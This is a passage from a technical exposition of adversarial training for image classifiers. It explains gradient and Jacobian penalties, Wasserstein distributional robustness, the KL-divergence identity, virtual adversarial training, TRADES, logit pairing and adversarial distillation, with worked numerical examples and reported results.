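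Part of this ratio comes from the first-order term, which averages to zero under noise. If the output matches the target exactly, that term is also zero under attack, and the ratio falls to 3,072, the number of inputs, because a random direction has on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length along the gradient. Even then, the noise would have to be 55 times as long to match the attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why larger images tend to make networks more vulnerable. Suppose a unit computes a randomly weighted sum of d pixel values. Standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the unit's output on the same scale for any image size. A maximum-norm attack can change every pixel by ε, so it can shift the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about ε√d. With ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.28 for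 a 28 × 28 greyscale image and 3.9 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights being smaller when d is larger.

Vulnerability grows at the same rate under other norms if the typical change per pixel is held constant. For a Euclidean attack, this means the radius grows as √d, which makes up for the smaller dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that vulnerability grows as √d at initialisation for most standard feed-forward networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. These networks therefore start out vulnerable, and adversarial training counters this by penalising the gradient.

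### Power iteration on the Jacobian

The loss gradient fades when a network is confident, as the scaled-up linear classifier showed. The Jacobian of the logits has no factor p − e_y and doesn't fade in this way. Roth and colleagues argue that adversarial training penalises the Jacobian itself, provided that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. Their penalty is the operator norm:

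$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

This is the largest logit change, in the q-norm, that an input change of size 1 in the p-norm can cause in the linearised network. When both norms are Euclidean, it equals the largest singular value of J, or spectral norm.

The power method computes the largest singular value, and each step of the attack matches a step of that method. Let f be the vector of logits. With Euclidean norms on both the inputs and the logits, one round of PGD goes as follows.

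1. Begin at a perturbed input x + εv, where v has length 1. The first v must be random, because at the clean input the logit distance is zero and has no gradient to follow.
2. Run the network forwards and compute the change in the logits, f(x + εv) − f(x). If the network is linear on the ball, this equals εJv. Scale it to length 1 and call the result u.
3. Run the network backwards to compute Jᵀu, the input direction that moves the logits fastest along u.
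4. Take a very long step in that direction and project back onto the ball. The new perturbation is εv, where v is now Jᵀu scaled to length 1.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ and rescales it, which is one step of the power method. Suppose J triples the first pixel's change and leaves the second's as it is. If v starts at (0.6, 0.8), one round gives (0.989, 0.147) and a second gives (0.9999, 0.016). The length of the logit change, divided by ε, rises from 1.97 to 2.97 and then to 2.9996, close to the maximum of 3. For a maximum-norm attack, step 4 replaces each coordinate of Jᵀu with its sign instead of rescaling the vector.

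The theorem has three conditions. First, the ball must lie inside a single linear region of a ReLU network, meaning that no perturbation in the ball switches any unit on or off. The forward and backward passes then use the same J throughout. Second, the step size must tend to infinity, so that each projection discards the previous position and keeps only the new direction. In the Euclidean case this condition is mild. A finite step multiplies v by the identity plus a multiple of JᵀJ, which favours the same direction but converges more slowly. Third, the attack's loss must be a norm of the logit change, and the theorem covers the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm for both inputs and logits. Under these conditions, training minimises

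$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}\big]$$

where λ is the weight on the adversarial term. Inside the linear region the equality is exact, which is more than the first-order expansion of the loss can offer. Roth and colleagues report that it also holds approximately on much larger balls, as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant.

Although the two iterations are equal, neither is guaranteed to reach the true operator norm. Computing the norm is NP-hard for some combinations, including maximum-norm attacks with Euclidean logit distance, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. For example, the iteration can get stuck when J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At v = (1, −1), the signs of JᵀJv are again (1, −1), so the attack stays there with a logit change of length 1.4. The direction (1, 1) would give 4.2. About one in ten uniformly random starting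 points in the square leads to the worse direction. In such cases, training penalises the logit change the search found, which is smaller than the operator norm.

Ordinary adversarial training chooses perturbations to increase the cross-entropy rather than the logit distance. The direction u in logit space is then p − e_y, scaled to length 1, regardless of the change the current perturbation has caused. With two classes, u always points from the correct logit to the wrong one, so repeated rounds on a linear region don't refine the perturbation. With more classes, u can turn towards the wrong class with the highest probability as the probabilities change. The operator norm also counts logit changes that don't affect the prediction. If an input direction raises every logit by 5, the power method may well converge to it, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same.

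Roth and colleagues use their theorem to explain why penalising the input gradient, or training on single-step attacks, protects poorly against multi-step attacks. A single pass corresponds to one iteration of the power method, which usually gives a poor approximation to the top singular direction. This explains failures against attacks on the logit distance, but not against attacks on the cross-entropy at very small radii, where the input gradient already determines the worst direction. A single-step attack on the cross-entropy falls short only when the radius is large enough for the probabilities or the Jacobian to change as the input moves.

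Roth and colleagues computed the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian for a seven-layer network on CIFAR10, at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training shrank the singular values substantially, and so did an explicit penalty on the spectral norm at each training image. The attacks lined up most strongly with the top singular directions. These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that training penalises the operator norm specifically, because a penalty on the loss gradient could also shrink the singular values.

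A penalty on the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices had almost no effect. The product of these norms limits the network's slope everywhere, including in regions with no data. A good robust classifier could be nearly flat around each class and change steeply in the empty space between classes. That steep change would greatly increase a global penalty but have little effect on one computed at the training images. Adversarial training also acts only around the data, so it belongs with these local penalties.

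### Adversaries that move the data distribution

Statisticians arrived at gradient penalties from another direction. In distributionally robust optimisation, an adversary replaces the training distribution with the worst one nearby, and the Wasserstein distance defines "nearby". To compute it, imagine each distribution as a pile of probability mass and find the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. For an order p of at least 1,

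$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min\;\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing the mass of P at z with the mass of Q at z′. At p = ∞, the distance is the furthest that any mass has to travel. Distances such as the KL divergence behave differently. As Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) note in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, they are effective when the set of possible inputs stays fixed, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over inputs absent from the data. Adversarial examples are inputs of this kind.

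Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that a W∞ limit of α lets the adversary move every training example by up to α. If the labels stay fixed, this is adversarial training. With finite p, the limit applies to an average over the examples, so the adversary can move some further than others. For smooth losses, Gao and colleagues prove that each type of limit produces its own gradient penalty as the radius shrinks. The table shows an example with four training inputs whose gradients have dual norms 1, 1, 1 and 5.

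| Distance | What the adversary must keep below α | Penalty, to first order | Increase in average loss at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | The largest move | α × mean gradient norm | 0.020 |
| W₂ | The root-mean-square move | α × root-mean-square gradient norm | 0.026 |
| W₁ | The average move | α × largest gradient norm | 0.050 |

With the W∞ budget, all four inputs move by 0.01. With the W₂ budget, the best moves are proportional to the gradients, about 0.004 for the three flat inputs and 0.019 for the steep one. With the W₁ budget, the steep input moves by 0.04 and the others do not move. An average budget therefore penalises the steepest examples more than a per-example budget does.

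Gao and colleagues prove that, for data with a continuous density, the largest gradient in the W₁ penalty approaches the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, as the number of examples grows. Finlay and colleagues warn that in a finite dataset the largest gradient at the training points can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the loss may be steepest between those points. They propose penalising both the average gradient, which corresponds to single-step adversarial training, and the largest one.

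For linear classifiers, the W₁ result is exact at every radius. With the logistic or hinge loss, Gao and colleagues find that the worst average loss equals the ordinary average loss plus α‖w‖∗. Unlike the penalty from adversarial training, this one is outside the loss and doesn't shrink on confident examples. To see why, take the classifier with ‖w‖∗ = 3, an input with margin 5 and α = 0.1. If the adversary has to move all the probability mass at this input by the same distance, at most 0.1, the logistic loss rises by only 0.0023. If only the average distance is limited to 0.1, the adversary can move 1% of the mass by a distance of 10, which lowers the margin of that 1% to −25 and raises the average loss by 0.25. Moving 0.1% of the mass by a distance of 100 raises it by 0.295, and moving ever smaller fractions proportionally farther brings the increase towards α‖w‖∗ = 0.3.

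This resembles the shared budget that Xu and colleagues used for support vector machines, but the equality here also holds for separable data. A Wasserstein adversary can move a tiny fraction of an example's mass so far that the budget used to move it past the hinge becomes negligible. The argument requires the loss to approach its steepest slope far from the data. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) states a similar condition for Lipschitz penalties.

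Deep networks rarely allow such exact formulas. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a price γ per unit of transport cost c, and use the duality

$$\sup_{W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_z\big(L(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here P₀ is the original distribution, z₀ is a point drawn from it, W_c is the minimum average transport cost, and ρ is the budget. If c is half the squared distance, the inner problem is the one Finlay and Oberman solved, with τ = 1/γ. Fixing γ therefore gives a penalty on the mean squared gradient, as in double backpropagation. Choosing γ so that W_c equals ρ gives the root mean square in the table.

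The penalty γc on the perturbation also makes the search for the worst input easier. If γ exceeds the largest curvature of the loss, L − γc has a single peak, so gradient ascent converges quickly and the maximiser is unique, as Danskin's theorem requires. Any γ also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which Sinha and colleagues use to certify robustness. However, a large γ keeps the perturbations small, and the method needs smooth activation functions in place of ReLUs. They therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

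Another advantage of the worst-case loss is that it keeps a convex training problem convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Every local minimum is therefore still a global one. Adding the gradient penalty directly can destroy convexity, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out.

An adversary with an average budget of α can do at least as much damage as one with a budget of α per example, because any attack within the per-example budget is also within the average budget. Suggala and colleagues therefore call distributional robustness the stronger requirement. The additional damage comes from moving some inputs much further than α while keeping their labels, which may be wrong for inputs moved far enough. A per-example budget better describes an attacker who can make only small changes to each image, while an average budget better suits uncertainty about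 the data as a whole, such as measurement errors that are usually small but occasionally large.

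## Second view: adversarial training penalises changes in the output distribution

The gradient view leaves a remainder that depends on the loss's curvature between the clean and perturbed inputs. For a classifier with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, part of that remainder is exactly the KL divergence between the network's clean and perturbed outputs, at every perturbation radius. Adversarial training therefore also penalises changes in what the network predicts.

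### An exact identity

Let z and z′ be the logits on the clean and the perturbed input, Δz = z′ − z the change, and p and p′ the corresponding probabilities. The cross-entropy on label y is the log of Σₖ exp(zₖ) minus the logit z_y. A perturbation therefore changes the loss by the change in that log-sum, minus Δz_y. The KL divergence contains the same log-sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_k p_k\,(\log p_k-\log p'_k)=\log\frac{\sum_k e^{z'_k}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}-p\cdot\Delta z$$

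Solving for the log-sum and substituting it into the loss gives

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+(p-e_y)\cdot\Delta z+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivation uses no approximation, so the identity holds for any network and for a perturbation of any size. The vector p − e_y is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The middle term, which we can call the label term, is therefore the change in loss that one would predict by treating the loss as linear in the logits. The KL divergence is whatever that prediction misses.

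A linear classifier's logits are linear in the input, so the label term equals the first-order estimate from the gradient view. The table splits the losses of the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) at radius 0.1, except in the last row, where the weights are 10 times larger and the radius is 0.4.

| Input | Margin, clean → worst | Label term | KL divergence | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
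| (−1, 1) | −3 → −3.3 | 0.2858 | 0.0019 | 0.2876 |
| (1, 1) | 1 → 0.7 | 0.0807 | 0.0092 | 0.0899 |
| (3, 1) | 5 → 4.7 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |
| (1, 1), larger weights and radius | 10 → −2 | 0.0005 | 2.1263 | 2.1269 |

In the first three rows, the label term accounts for most of the increase, and the gradient view describes the penalty well. In the last row, the network starts out confident and correct, and the perturbation reverses its answer. The label term is negligible there, so almost all of the increase is KL divergence.

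In a deep network the logits are nonlinear in the input, so the label term is no longer exactly linear in the perturbation. The gradient view then omits both the curvature of the logits, weighted by p − e_y, and the KL divergence.

### What the label contributes

The same algebra works when the label is a probability distribution q over the classes. The loss is then the cross-entropy of the network's output against q, and the label term becomes (p − q)·Δz. Ordinary adversarial training sets q = e_y. If the label is the network's own clean output, q = p, the label term vanishes and only the KL divergence remains.

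Averaging over the labels also gives this result. If the label is drawn at random from p, the average of p − e_y is p − p = 0. On the input (1, 1), the network gives label +1 a probability of 0.731. The perturbation in the table raises the loss on that label by 0.0899 and lowers the loss on label −1 by 0.2101. Weighted by the labels' probabilities, the two changes add up to 0.0092, which is the KL divergence.

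This resembles Bishop's argument about noise, in which the awkward term disappears once the network's output matches the average target. If the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels at x, the label term likewise averages to zero for any fixed perturbation. But in adversarial training the perturbation isn't fixed, because the adversary sees the label before choosing it. For any label distribution that the network has matched, the average of the worst increases is at least as large as the worst average:

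$$\sum_y p_y\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[L_y(x+\delta)-L_y(x)\big]\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

Here L_y is the loss on label y. The gap can be wide. At (1, 1) with radius 0.1, an adversary who knows the label raises the average loss by 0.127, by lowering the score when the label is +1 and raising it when the label is −1. An adversary who must choose before seeing the label can raise it by at most 0.0092.

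A second bound applies to a single example with a known label. Let S be the most that any perturbation in the ball can change the difference between two logits. The label term is a sum over the wrong classes of their probability times such a change, so it never exceeds (1 − p_y)S in size, and

$$\Big|\max_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big]-\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\Big|\;\le\;(1-p_y)\,S$$

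For the confident example in the last row of the table, the right-hand side is 0.0005, while both maxima are about 2.13. Training with or without the label therefore penalises that example almost equally. For the input (1, 1) with the original weights, the bound is 0.081, about nine times the KL divergence, so it is not very informative. The two objectives are nearly equal on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, but can differ greatly on the rest.

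The two adversaries differ most on inputs the network gets wrong. For example, the network misclassifies the input (−1, 1) with a margin of −3. An adversary that uses the label lowers the margin to −3.3. An adversary that maximises the KL divergence raises it to −2.7, because moving towards the boundary changes the output slightly more than moving away (a KL divergence of 0.0022 against 0.0019). Reducing the KL divergence at this input therefore means keeping the wrong answer. The ordinary loss counteracts this on labelled data, but nothing counteracts it on unlabelled data.

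A pure KL penalty is also zero for a network that gives the same output on every input, so it only works alongside a term that makes the network fit the data. The ordinary adversarial loss already contains such a term.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues built a training method around the adversary without a label in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). The objective is

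$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\Big]$$

The hat means that the algorithm treats the clean output as a constant when computing the gradient for the weights. This output acts as a "virtual" label, which the network should also give at x + r. The first average needs labelled data, but the second can include unlabelled examples. The method's main purpose was to learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

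Finding r takes more care than in ordinary adversarial training. The KL divergence has its minimum at the clean input, so its gradient is zero there and the search can't start from that point, as with the logit distance in Roth and colleagues' attack. One has to use second derivatives instead.

Write s_y for the gradient of log p_y with respect to the input. Expanding log p′_y to second order and averaging over p gives a linear term, Σ p_y s_y. This is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1, so the term is zero. The same trick removes part of the quadratic term and leaves

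$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_y p_y\,s_y s_y^\top$$

F is the input Fisher information, a matrix that a later section uses to measure how much a network's output depends on its input. On a Euclidean ball, the quadratic form is largest when δ points along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1(F)$$

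*Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) derives this result, and Miyato and colleagues give the same expression. For a maximum-norm ball, the largest value of the quadratic form over the ball replaces ε²λ₁, and this value generally isn't an eigenvalue.

Miyato and colleagues use the power method to find the eigenvector without computing F, which here takes the place of J⊤J. In each round they compute the gradient of the KL divergence at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the clean input along the current direction d, which gives a vector proportional to Fd. After the last round they place the perturbed input at the full distance ε along the new direction and compute the actual KL divergence there, so they use the quadratic approximation only to choose the direction.

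One round was enough in their experiments. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 14.18% after one round, 14.19% after two and 14.25% after four. They infer that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second largest, but this may not hold for other data or networks. With one round, training takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) point out in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* that the eigenvector's sign matters, because the quadratic form takes the same value at δ and −δ but the true KL divergence does not. In the last row of the table, lowering the margin from 10 to −2 produces a divergence of 2.13, while raising it from 10 to 22 produces only 0.0005. The sign the power method returns depends on its random start, so the method can easily return the direction with the smaller divergence.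 Kim and colleagues evaluate both directions and keep the one with the larger divergence. Their method trained in fewer passes over the data, but it also added artificial examples near the decision boundary, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of sign alone.

### How the KL penalty compares with gradient penalties

The largest difference from the first-order gradient penalty is that, at small radii, the KL divergence scales with ε² rather than ε. On the input (1, 1), reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the label term from 0.0807 to 0.0081 and the KL divergence from 0.0092 to 0.00009. The label term is about 9 times the KL divergence at the first radius and about 90 times at the second. A fixed coefficient on the KL divergence therefore cannot reproduce adversarial training with labels at small radii, because the coefficient would have to grow as 1/ε. Miyato and colleagues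 note that only the product αε² affects their penalty at small radii, so tuning either α or ε is enough.

The KL penalty is closer to the squared gradient penalty of double backpropagation. The vector s_y is −g, where g is the gradient of the loss on label y, so F is the average of gg⊤ over labels drawn from the network's output distribution. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest mean squared slope of the loss in any direction. For a two-class linear model, all these gradients lie along w, and the penalty equals ε²/2 times the mean squared gradient norm, up to higher-order terms.

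For a softmax classifier with Jacobian J, the matrix can also be written as

$$F=J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

Roth and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian involves J⊤J, without the matrix in the middle. That matrix removes equal shifts of all the logits, but it also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. λ₁ can therefore be small even when the network is not robust. In the table's last row it is 0.023, although a large perturbation changes the output completely. In regression the matrix in the middle disappears. Abbas and colleagues show that if the outputs are the means of Gaussian distributions with variance σ², the KL divergence is exactly the squared change in the outputs divided by 2σ². The small-radius penalty is then ε²/(2σ²) times the squared spectral norm of J.

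Random noise penalises the same matrix, F, much more weakly. Averaged over random directions of length ε, the quadratic form is ε²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, where n is the number of inputs, as Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. For two classes, that sum is the penalty ‖∇f‖²/(f(1 − f)) that Bishop derived for cross-entropy. With ten classes, F has at most nine positive eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs per image, the penalty in the worst direction is therefore at least 341 times the average over random directions.

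A larger coefficient can make up for the weaker average, but not for every difference. Miyato and colleagues compared virtual adversarial training with a version that uses random directions and with ordinary adversarial training. The table gives test error in per cent on clean images. They ran the two label-based versions only on MNIST.

| Method | MNIST, all labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | MNIST, 100 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
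|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial penalty | 1.11 | 6.67 | – | – |
| Random directions | 0.84 | 6.30 | 6.81 | 18.56 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.64 | 5.81 | 1.36 | 14.87 |

On MNIST, the difference between the virtual and Euclidean versions is small, about the size of the variation between runs. Virtual adversarial training has a clearer advantage over random directions, particularly with few labels. Random directions also make the weight updates noisier. To test whether this explained the gap, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random directions per update on MNIST and tuned the coefficient. This reduced the noise early in training to about the level of virtual adversarial training, which still performed better.

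These results concern generalisation, and the best radii were large. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 images perturbed at the best radius as "on the verge of total corruption". The small-radius formula is therefore a better account of how the method chooses the perturbation direction than of the penalty the network receives.

### TRADES: a bound on the robust error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived a similar penalty from a different starting point, a bound on the number of mistakes. Their method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. The penalty's coefficient, 1/λ, sets how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

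The theorem concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f. Let R_rob be the robust error, the probability that some perturbation in the ball makes the classifier wrong, and let R*_nat be the lowest error any classifier can achieve on clean inputs. For a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss, let R_φ be the expected loss and R*_φ its minimum. Then

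$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

The function ψ depends on φ and converts excess loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ is the identity function. The bound holds for every data distribution and every positive λ, provided that φ is never negative, φ(0) is at least 1, and φ is "classification-calibrated", meaning that predicting the less likely class always gives a higher expected loss than the best possible prediction.

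The proof divides the robust error into inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. By known results on surrogate losses, the first term of the bound limits the excess clean error. An input near the boundary has some x′ in its ball for which f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so φ of their product is at least 1 and the input counts at least once in the second term. This step needs φ to be at least 1 for all negative values, which doesn't follow from the stated conditions but does hold for the losses in the paper, all of which decrease as their argument grows. The logistic loss must use base-2 logarithms, since with natural logarithms φ(0) would be only 0.69.

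Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is as tight as possible, meaning that some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it, though it can be looser for typical data. They tested it by training a network to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST and found a gap of 0.006 to 0.007 between the two sides, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

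### From the theorem to the KL penalty

To turn the theorem into a training objective, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and let λ absorb its effect. For more than two classes, they replace φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) with a loss between the two output distributions, divided by λ, and name cross-entropy as an example. They approximate the maximum with PGD. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient is zero at the clean input, so the search starts from a small random displacement. Unlike virtual adversarial training, the algorithm differentiates through both outputs when it updates the weights, so training can also reduce the penalty by moving the clean output towards the perturbed one.

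Later work usually describes the penalty as a KL divergence, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) do in *SORA*. That is a small change from cross-entropy, but it matters for the theorem. The cross-entropy between two outputs is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output:

$$-\sum_k p_k\log p'_k=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+H(p)$$

If a perturbation changes the predicted class in a two-class problem, the class that the clean output favours has a perturbed probability of at most ½. For a fixed perturbed output, the cross-entropy is linear in the clean output. It is at least log 2 (1 bit) when the clean output is either evenly split or certain, so it is also at least 1 bit in between. Cross-entropy in bits is therefore at least 1 whenever the prediction changes, just as φ is in the proof.

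No fixed multiple of the KL divergence is an upper bound on the number of changed predictions. If the output moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the prediction changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The theorem therefore motivates the KL penalty but does not guarantee that a small penalty means a small robust error. Robustness also requires confident clean predictions, which have to come from the ordinary loss.

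Miyato and colleagues independently added the missing entropy term, H(p), to virtual adversarial training as a separate penalty, to make predictions on unlabelled images more confident. This reduced the error with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels from 14.18% to 13.15%. With equal coefficients, the entropy and divergence penalties add up to the cross-entropy between clean and perturbed outputs.

### TRADES against training with labels

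Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with adversarial training on CIFAR10, using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and a maximum-norm radius of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale). The table gives robust accuracies under 20-step PGD attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
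| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Output penalty with random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |

With the smaller coefficient, TRADES did slightly better on both measures. With the larger one, it gained nearly ten points of robust accuracy and lost about two and a half points on clean images. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the two methods were nearly equal, at 96.01% and 96.07%. The last row shows stability training, an earlier method that compares outputs under random Gaussian noise. It kept the clean accuracy but provided almost no protection, so searching for the worst perturbation matters far more for robustness than it did for Miyato and colleagues' clean test error.

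The coefficient controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, as intended. In a smaller network, a ResNet-18, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Ordinary adversarial training has no such coefficient, though one can change its radius or mix in clean examples.

It is less clear whether omitting the label from the penalty produced the gain. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) reports a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD adversarial training. It reached 82.7% accuracy on clean images and 52.5% against a 20-step attack with a radius of 8/255. Both figures are higher than those of the TRADES ResNet-18 with 1/λ = 5. The two papers used different training settings and slightly different attacks, so this doesn't show that training with labels is better. But it suggests that training details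 can matter as much as the choice of penalty, and that part of the 2019 gap may reflect an undertrained or overtrained baseline.

Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced the accuracy of Liu and Ojha's PGD-trained network from 52.5% to 48.9%. The 2019 figures for TRADES are probably a few points too high because they rest mostly on PGD. There is some evidence that TRADES's advantage doesn't come from gradient masking. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each network with perturbations computed on the other, TRADES classified 70.1% correctly and the network trained with labels 66.0%.

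### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits themselves. As Zhang and colleagues present it, the objective is

$$\alpha L(x')+(1-\alpha)L(x)+\tfrac1\lambda\,\|z-z'\|_2$$

where x′ comes from an attack on the ordinary loss with the true label. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who proposed the method in 2018, reported that it raised accuracy under PGD attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a network trained in this way more thoroughly and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%.

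A penalty on output distances can be sound. For regression with Gaussian outputs, the squared distance is the KL divergence up to a constant, and if z′ were the furthest logits reachable within the ball, the penalty would limit every change in the logits. But the attack in logit pairing searches for a high loss, not a large distance, and the penalty applies only at the point it finds. A network's logits can stay close at those points even if its prediction changes elsewhere in the ball. TRADES searches for the point where its own penalty is largest, but it also depends on how good the search is.

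A network can also reduce the penalty by scaling down all its logits, which changes no prediction. Finlay and Oberman described the same weakness for gradients. Only the two cross-entropy terms counteract this scaling.

### A fixed teacher instead of the network's own output

Virtual adversarial training and TRADES compare the perturbed output with the network's own clean output. In adversarial distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies the target. The teacher's weights are fixed, and the student learns to give on a perturbed input the probabilities t that the teacher gives on the clean one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that this is adversarial training with soft labels, meaning labels that are probabilities:

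$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p')=-\sum_k t_k\log p'_k-H(t)$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy with t as the label. The entropy H(t) depends only on the teacher, so both objectives give the same gradient for the student's logits, p′ − t. Suppose the teacher's output is (0.9, 0.1) and the student's perturbed output is (0.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy is 0.551, the teacher's entropy is 0.325, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.226. The gradient is (−0.3, 0.3), and it reaches zero when the student's first probability is 0.9. With the hard label (1, 0), the gradient would be (−0.4, 0.4) and would approach zero only as that probability approached 1.

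Melis and colleagues state the result for a fixed perturbed input. It also holds under the inner maximisation, because H(t) doesn't depend on the perturbation either, so the same δ maximises both objectives. The equivalence therefore holds up to a constant at every radius, provided both methods attack the same objective.

Setting q = t in the identity from the start of this section gives a perturbed loss equal to the clean soft-label loss plus (p − t)·Δz plus KL(p‖p′). As the student's clean output approaches the teacher's, the label term (p − t)·Δz approaches zero, leaving KL(p‖p′), the penalty used in virtual adversarial training. Before that point, the teacher can also correct the student's mistakes, and the student can no longer avoid the penalty by giving a constant output.

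Melis and colleagues use the distillation term to train networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. They combine it with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by passing the whole range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. The PGD loss is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true worst-case loss when the teacher's output replaces the hard label, but they report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. Distilling output probabilities improved certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over distilling internal features.

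### Which output comes first

Papers differ in the order of the two outputs in the KL divergence. Miyato and colleagues put the clean output first, while Terzi and colleagues put the perturbed output first, as does *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) in its description of TRADES. Zhang and colleagues say that one can swap them.

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence makes no difference to second order, because both directions have the same Fisher matrix, so the eigenvalue result holds for either. On the input (1, 1), the two directions give 0.0092 and 0.0096. But for the confident network whose margin falls from 10 to −2, KL(p‖p′) is 2.1 and KL(p′‖p) is 8.4. The second value is high because the perturbed output gives most of its probability to a class that had almost none in the clean output.

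The exact identity singles out one direction. Expanding the loss around the perturbed input instead of the clean one gives

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+(p'-e_y)\cdot\Delta z-\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$$

in which the reversed divergence appears with a minus sign. Terzi and colleagues write that one can express adversarial training as the clean loss plus a multiple of the largest KL(p′‖p). That is a different objective. It leaves out the label term, which dominates at small radii, and at large radii it replaces the divergence in the identity with one that can be several times larger.

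Whether the distillation result holds also depends on the order of the KL arguments. KL(p′‖t) contains the entropy of the student's output, which depends on the student's weights, so minimising it is not the same as training on soft labels. The entropy term also favours uncertain predictions on perturbed inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses this order for unlabelled data, with an ordinarily trained network as the teacher.

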